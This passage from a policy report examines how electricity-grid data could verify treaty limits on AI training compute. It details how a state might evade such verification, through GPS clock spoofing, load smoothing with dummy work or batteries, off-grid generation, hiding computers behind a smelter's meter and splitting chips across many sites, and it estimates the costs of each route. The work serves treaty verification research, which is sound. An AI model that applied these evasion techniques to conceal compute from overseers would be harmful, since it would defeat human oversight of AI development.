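The analysis leaves out forgers who know about the low-side alarm, who might defeat it by adding artificial noise. A state could also avoid the alarm by adding Hc to its real readings, which would leave the real meter error in place. The test is therefore most useful against a state that has to invent a whole period of data, for example to cover months in which it kept no record it was willing to show.

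### Attacks on the clock

The civilian satellite signals that set the clocks in PMUs are public and predictable, so someone with a transmitter can imitate, or "spoof", them. *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks* (Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler, 2012) found that a timing error of a few tens of microseconds puts a PMU outside the accuracy standard. The standard allows a total error of 1 per cent in each phasor, which a clock error alone reaches at 26.5 microseconds on a 60 Hz grid, equivalent to an angle of 0.573 degrees.

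The magazine article *Going Up Against Time* describes tests in which two PMUs in one room measured the same voltage, while one took its time from a receiver exposed to false signals. The false signal took over the receiver gradually, moving its clock by 2 microseconds in the first ten minutes. The drift then sped up and broke the standard's limit about 11 minutes after the start. Four minutes after the takeover, the two PMUs disagreed by about 10 degrees. When the researchers stopped the false signal, the receiver lost its lock and showed an alarm on its front panel, but the PMU went on using the wrong time for about half an hour. Only the comparison with the second PMU had revealed the drift.

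*Undetectable GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (2022) describes using false GPS signals to shift a phasor measurement unit's clock by a tiny amount each second. The total error grows, but a test on any single moment finds nothing wrong. Authenticating the satellite signal doesn't fully solve the problem. Europe's Galileo satellites offer a service that lets receivers check whether a navigation message is genuine. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports that, in tests on two commercial receivers and two software-based ones, false signals passed this check after the attackers had also manipulated the receiver's internal time.

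GPS spoofing does limited damage to verification. It shifts every angle at a PMU equally, according to *On PMU Data Integrity under GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2020), so the power calculated there stays correct, as it would with any clock error. An error of 400 microseconds also makes no practical difference to an interval meter that totals electricity use over half an hour.

The error does matter if the verifier works out the power on a line from the angles at its two ends. On the 345-kilovolt line used as an example earlier, an error of 0.573 degrees changes the result by about 39 MW, which is more than many undeclared sites would draw. Comparing that result with the power measured directly at one end would reveal the bad clock. A state that wanted wrong times in its records could edit them without a transmitter. It might still find it useful to claim that somebody had spoofed its clocks, since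 a verifier that knows PMU clocks are vulnerable can't easily reject that claim.

### Sensors that the verifier owns

All the tests described so far need at least one reading that the state can't alter. Arms control engineers have worked for decades on how to get such readings. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts from two parties who each expect the other to cheat but must both trust the same monitoring system.

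Digital signatures solve part of the problem. A sealed sensor uses a secret key to attach a code to each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one digit has been altered. The host state can read everything the sensor sends, which reassures it that the device isn't spying, but it can't forge a reading. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommended that the nuclear test-ban network use public-key methods and authenticate data at all critical stations. The network's stations now authenticate their data at source.

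A signature proves where a reading came from and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the sensor measures the whole load. An accurate signed meter on one of the two connections to Dominion's data centre would normally record only half of the site's power. High-voltage meters also read a scaled-down copy of the current from a separate transformer. If that transformer doesn't match its label, the meter will sign a wrong number. Signatures do only the second of the two jobs that Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, calls authentication: making sure that the equipment reports accurately on what it monitors, and making sure that the data came from that equipment unaltered.

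Checking the sensors and wiring requires people on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adopting two practices from nuclear inspections in data centres: tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check in person, and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. At a substation, the equivalent would be filming the sealed sensors and tracing the wiring to find any line that bypasses them. The verifier would also have to protect its own network. GCN (2021) reported that a Greek team had interrupted and falsified data from networked earthquake sensors.

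The state also knows where fixed sensors are and can build its site elsewhere. A verifier could instead move portable kits around at short notice. Twenty kits, each moved once a month, could cover 240 substations a year. If 2,000 substations in the country could supply a large site, the chance of covering the right one would be 12 per cent in a year and about 47 per cent over five years. The state could switch the site off whenever a kit arrived, but it would lose computing time, and readings that fell to zero just before each visit would look suspicious. The state could also alter the load itself in subtler ways, in which case even a perfect sensor would record a true but misleading number.

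### Readings from across the border

Lines between countries usually have meters at both ends, so a neighbouring operator holds a record that the suspected state can't edit. The more electricity the state trades, the more this record shows. Over any period, generation plus imports must equal use plus exports plus losses. Border meters establish the imports and exports, but a state that hid 50 MW of use could also report 50 MW less generation, and the totals would still balance.

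Luxembourg imports most of its electricity, so its neighbours' meter readings would be a strong check on its records. If A in the triangle belonged to a neighbouring country, that country's readings on the two lines would be enough to calculate the use at both B and C, provided the lines were described accurately. The United States and China each trade only a small share of their electricity with neighbours, so border readings would reveal almost nothing about an individual site there. A neighbour, whether hostile or allied, might also have reasons to misreport.

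### Audits of the raw archive

Electricity data exists in several copies. A modern interval meter usually stores weeks or months of readings in its own memory, and the grid company keeps copies in its collection system and billing records. A state that altered the verifier's copy would have to alter the others too, or a comparison could expose the change. Auditors would choose customers and dates at random, read the meters on site and check the readings against the verifier's copy. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos proposed something similar for the test-ban network, where each station would protect its sensors against tampering and keep its own short-term archive.

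A random audit of a small share of customers will probably miss a single falsified record. If a state has falsified one customer's record out of 3,000, an audit of 300 has a 10 per cent chance of including it. If it has falsified ten, the chance of including at least one rises to 65 per cent. Even an audit of every listed customer would miss an undeclared site that isn't on the list. To look for such sites, the verifier could choose part of its sample from satellite images, picking a large building or a power line and asking to see the meter that serves it.

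The state could also give the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's archive, a short code that would no longer match the archive if anyone later changed a reading. The code reveals practically nothing about the readings, so sharing it would not raise the security concerns that sharing the data would. The state could still falsify readings before making the fingerprint, so inspectors would also need to check some of the sensors and the meters' own memories.

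### Recorders in wall sockets

FNET/GridEye, run by the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is the existing system closest to the active monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe. Its recorders plug into ordinary wall sockets and measure the grid's frequency and voltage angle about ten times a second, using navigation satellites to keep time. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a recorder in an embassy or in a neighboring country on the same grid could track a whole region's frequency without the operator's help.

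Such recorders can detect only large, sudden changes. Cheerla notes that wide-area monitoring can detect events in which load drops off the grid, but that this is different from recording how one facility behaved. If the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before the Virginia disconnection of July 2026, the disconnection raised it by 0.092 Hz. At that rate, a 100 MW site that switched off would have raised it by about 0.0024 Hz, roughly a tenth of its normal variation. A site that ran steadily would leave no trace in the frequency, because generators would already have adjusted to its load.

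Grid frequency varies unpredictably, and the variation is the same across the whole grid, so forensic laboratories use the mains hum in audio recordings to check when they were made. A verifier with one frequency recorder on the grid could likewise check, hour by hour, whether a state's phasor measurement unit (PMU) data matched the true frequency. Data that the state had invented or copied from another week would fail this check unless the state had also inserted the real frequency history. The check would not detect a state that kept the true frequency and altered only the power readings, and it would not work on half-hourly meter readings, which do not include frequency.

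## Real loads that are disguised or kept off the grid

A state could leave its records alone and change the electricity use they describe. Every reading would then be accurate, so neither the operator's consistency checks nor a verifier's sealed sensor would find an error, and nobody would have to maintain a false archive. The state could smooth a site's load cycle, generate its power on site, put the computers behind a factory's meter or spread them among many buildings. Each disguise affects the records differently:

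| Disguise | PMU data | Interval meters | Large-load register | Evidence from outside the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the load cycle | Rhythm weakens or disappears | Same load, or a larger and flatter one | No change | Inspection of the racks and software |
| Generating power on site | Nothing, unless the site keeps a grid connection | Little or nothing | Perhaps a backup connection | Fuel deliveries, heat, turbine orders |
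| Sharing a factory's connection | Rhythm, unless the site smooths it | A higher total, unless the factory cuts production | The factory only | The factory's output and cooling equipment |
| Splitting the chips among sites | Weak rhythms at many substations | Many medium-sized steady loads | Nothing below the threshold | Chip sales, staff, data links |

### Smoothing the load cycle

Owners of legitimate AI sites already want to smooth the load cycle, because large swings can damage turbines and other grid equipment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares software, chip settings and batteries as ways to do this.

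Their software, Firefly, monitors how busy each chip is. When activity falls, it starts unneeded matrix multiplications, and it stops them when training resumes. Firefly slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but checking the chips every millisecond took up many ordinary processor cores. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a simpler method used on a Meta cluster. The dummy work runs all the time and gives way when it starts to delay the training. It can draw nearly 800 W on each chip, slows applications by less than 3 per cent and takes one setting to switch on. Meta's engineers report that it removed the training pulses completely from a region-scale cluster. They base this on a plot of the cluster's power, but several days of PMU data could reveal a rhythm too weak to see there.

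Nvidia's GB200 chips also let an operator set a minimum power level. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting this minimum at 90 per cent of the chips' rated power raised energy use by 10.5 per cent. Filling the dips with wasted power therefore makes the site's load look larger and flatter in interval-meter records, which is the pattern a verifier would search for. The minimum can't be set above 90 per cent and brief peaks reach 110 per cent, so this method alone could not keep a 100 MW training job within a 10 MW range.

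Batteries can smooth the load without that waste. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype that sits between the power supply and a server rack. Its battery charges when the chips' demand drops and discharges when it rises, so the power drawn from the grid changes slowly, over 30 seconds or more. The training software needs no changes. The same Stanford group's *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) puts the parts for a 10 kW unit at $3,500. A 100 MW site would need about 10,000 units, or $35 million of parts. That is less than 2 per cent of the price of the 65,000 H100s the site could hold, at roughly $30,000 each. Some sites may not need new hardware. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) cites research finding that data centres' existing backup-power units can smooth AI loads cost-effectively.

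### Utility limits on swings

Utilities increasingly require large customers to smooth their power draw. Southern Company limits each such customer's swings at the connection point to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz, according to Cheerla. *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026), a presentation by one of the company's engineers, explains that the lower band covers the grid's natural frequencies and the upper band covers those at which turbine shafts twist.

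The limits apply to each frequency separately, so their effect depends on the shape of the cycle. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, break a square load cycle into sine waves. If the site spends equal time at high and low power, the sine wave at the cycle's own frequency has an amplitude of

A = 2S / π

where S is the full swing from low to high. A 12 MW swing gives an amplitude of 7.6 MW. That would meet the 10 MW limit if the company measures from the average, but not if it measures from trough to peak, which would be 15.3 MW. A 100 MW site whose power falls by 40 per cent in each step has an amplitude of 25 MW and breaks the limit either way. A 10 MW site with the same proportional fall has an amplitude of 2.5 MW and complies either way.

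Limits like these will therefore weaken the training rhythm at the largest sites but not at small ones. The verifier loses PMU evidence mainly at the sites where it needs that evidence least, because the largest sites are the easiest to find with interval meters and satellites.

### Energy for a cycle and energy for a steady load

Flattening a fast cycle takes very little stored energy. Suppose a site alternates between 94 and 106 MW at 0.4 Hz, the frequency of the swings at Dominion's data centre in Virginia. To hold the grid's supply at 100 MW, the storage has to absorb 6 MW for 1.25 seconds and then release it:

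6 MW × 1.25 s = 7.5 MJ ≈ 2 kWh

An electric kettle uses that much energy in about 40 minutes. The equipment must still carry 6 MW, and it goes through about 35,000 cycles a day, which would quickly wear out a small battery. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that supercapacitors, which store charge without a chemical reaction, tolerate very frequent cycling but can't supply power for minutes.

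Hiding the whole 100 MW would take 2,400 MWh a day, more than a million times as much. No battery can do this for long, because the site would have to recharge it from the same grid connection, so the power has to come from another source.

Load dips from equipment failures are harder to hide than the regular rhythm of training. If a failure cuts a site's load by 40 MW for three minutes, covering the dip takes 2 MWh, about a thousand times the energy needed to smooth one cycle of the rhythm. Smoothing hardware sized for the rhythm would leave these dips visible, which makes them a better sign of training. A determined state could fill them with dummy work on the chips that are still running. With twenty such failures a day, this would waste 40 MWh, less than 2 per cent of the site's daily consumption. The owner of a legitimate site has less reason to do this, since a utility mainly wants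 the load to change slowly.

### Generating power on site

A site with its own power plant and no grid connection would not appear in any of the three records. On-site generation used to be unusual enough to attract attention, but American developers who can't wait years for a connection now often plan for it. In early 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks US energy projects, counted 46 planned data centres that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of 56,000 MW. That was about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity then planned in the country. By March the Trump administration also had a plan for self-powered data centres, though Inside Climate News found few details in it. Some of the planned sites will probably use their generators only until the grid connection is ready, so their connection requests would still appear in a register.

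A site that burns fuel to generate its own power leaves evidence outside the electricity grid's records. A gas plant that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 250 MW of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity. That is roughly 600,000 cubic metres of gas a day, about as much as 190,000 British homes use on an average day. The site would need a pipeline, and gas companies meter large deliveries as electricity companies do. The state may control the gas records too, but it would have to falsify a second network's records. Generating the same power from diesel would take about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tanker lorries.

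Going off the grid also makes a site hotter. The computers turn their 100 MW into heat, and the generators release another 150 MW, so the site gives off two and a half times as much heat as it would with a grid supply. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, took aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. It reported that 33 of the 35 gas turbines there were hot, but the permit the county issued that July covered 15. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling equipment is another clue, because a 10 MW computing site uses cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Among US commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

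Other sources of power leave different traces. A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, but it gives off about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity. Solar power needs no fuel, but supplying a steady 100 MW would take about 10 square kilometres of panels, plus batteries for the night.

Most owners would want a backup grid connection, which would bring the site back into the records. A register might list a 100 MW connection while the meter shows almost no use. This alone would not prove much, because the large loads on the Texas grid also drew only about half their approved capacity. But if the site had five 25 MW turbines and one failed while all were running, the site would suddenly draw up to 25 MW from the grid, and a PMU would record the jump. A state could avoid this by installing spare turbines or accepting interruptions, but it would still have to obtain the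 turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large ones, and their order books are full for years. A verifier could monitor their sales much as it would monitor chip factories, though many more companies make small engines.

A computing site inside an existing power station would avoid most of these difficulties, since the fuel supply, cooling towers and heat are already there. As a commercial precedent, Amazon planned to supply a data-centre campus directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, until federal regulators rejected an expansion of the arrangement in 2024. The state's records would show only that the station sends out less power. Suppose a coal station generates 1,000 MW and uses 50 MW itself. If computers take another 100 MW, the station sends out 850 MW instead of 950 MW and burns 12 per cent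 more coal for each MWh sent out. A verifier could detect this by comparing the station's fuel use with its output over several years.

On-site fuel use reveals a long programme of training, but not necessarily a single short run. The run forbidden by the draft treaty would use only about 430 MWh on H100s, including cooling. Diesel generators could produce that from about 110,000 litres of fuel, or four tanker lorries' worth, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s usually has enough backup generators to do it.

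### Computers behind a factory's meter

The grid meter at a factory usually measures the whole site's power use, and the company owns the wiring inside the fence. Suppose an aluminium smelter draws 500 MW and makes about 860 tonnes a day, at 14 MWh a tonne. Its owner then adds a building with 50 MW of computers, or about 33,000 H100s. The meter would read 550 MW, and the smelter would appear to use 15.4 MWh a tonne. Some old smelters use that much, but a sudden rise at one plant would be hard to explain.

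The owner could avoid the rise by making less aluminium. If the smelter cut its own load to 450 MW, the meter would stay at 500 MW and production would fall by 86 tonnes a day. At an assumed price of $2,500 a tonne, sales would fall by about $78 million a year, partly offset by buying less raw material. The register entry would still be accurate, since the site is a smelter with a 500 MW connection. Only PMU data might show the computers, because a 12 MW training rhythm would be noticeable against a smelter's steady load, even at 2.4 per cent of the total. A steelworks with an electric arc furnace would hide the computers better, because the furnace's irregular swings could mask the rhythm.

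If a smelter's operator cut metal production to power hidden computers and smoothed their load, the site would look ordinary in all three grid records. This is probably the hardest of these disguises to detect with electricity data. The verifier would have to compare the smelter's metal sales with its power use, look for cooling equipment that smelting doesn't need, or inspect the site. Comparing sales with power use works only if the computers draw a lot of power. Computers drawing 10 MW would reduce output by only 17 tonnes a day, or 2 per cent, which ordinary maintenance could explain. An agreement could instead require a separate meter for each large building at an industrial site, but inspectors would have to check that the meters covered all the wiring.

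### Splitting the chips among many sites

A state could also divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. With cooling, each site would draw about 7.5 MW, far below the 50 MW threshold of the American registers but well above the European one. Owners can also get under a threshold by running the chips more slowly. On Meta's cluster, cutting the power of each GB200 chip by 25 per cent, from 1,200 to 900 W, reduced its performance by 12 per cent. Chips account for about 70 per cent of a rack's power, so the same cut would bring a 55 MW site down to about 45 MW.

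Interval meters would still record each site as a steady load of 7.5 MW. Britain could have at most 4,000 customers that large, so a verifier could check them all in the data, though it could visit only a few. The signal in PMU data would be weaker. If each site's power fell by 30 per cent between computing phases, its swing would be a little over 2 MW, too small for Southern Company's limit to require smoothing. But if all 20 sites changed phase at the same time, their combined swing would be about 45 MW.

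Splitting the chips between sites doesn't necessarily hide that combined rhythm. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated grids in western and north-eastern North America and found that spreading data centres out could make oscillations stronger. Krajacic and colleagues show why the result varies from place to place. The effects of two sites reach a distant point at different stages of their cycles. If each site alone would cause an oscillation of the same size, together they cause one twice as large when their effects arrive in step and none when they arrive exactly out of step. A distant PMU might therefore detect synchronised computing somewhere in a region without locating it. Some training methods also let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges, and the sites' rhythms would then drift apart.

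Small sites are also harder to spot by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, so the test gives little evidence about sites of 7.5 MW. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and an entire 100 kW facility fits inside a 12-metre container.

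Each extra site needs a building, a power supply, data links and technicians, any of which could expose the programme. Suppose a verifier has a 50 per cent chance of finding one large site. If the state builds 20 small ones instead, and finding any one proves a violation, the state is better off only if each has less than a 3.4 per cent chance of discovery, about a fifteenth of the large site's. That may be achievable if the verifier has only satellites, but it is less likely if the verifier also has informants, because 20 small sites together need at least as many workers as one large site.

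The state has the same number of chips however it divides them, so sales records are as useful against 20 sites as against one, but they are far from complete. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the AI chips Epoch has counted, though it was meant to cover only the biggest facilities and a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.
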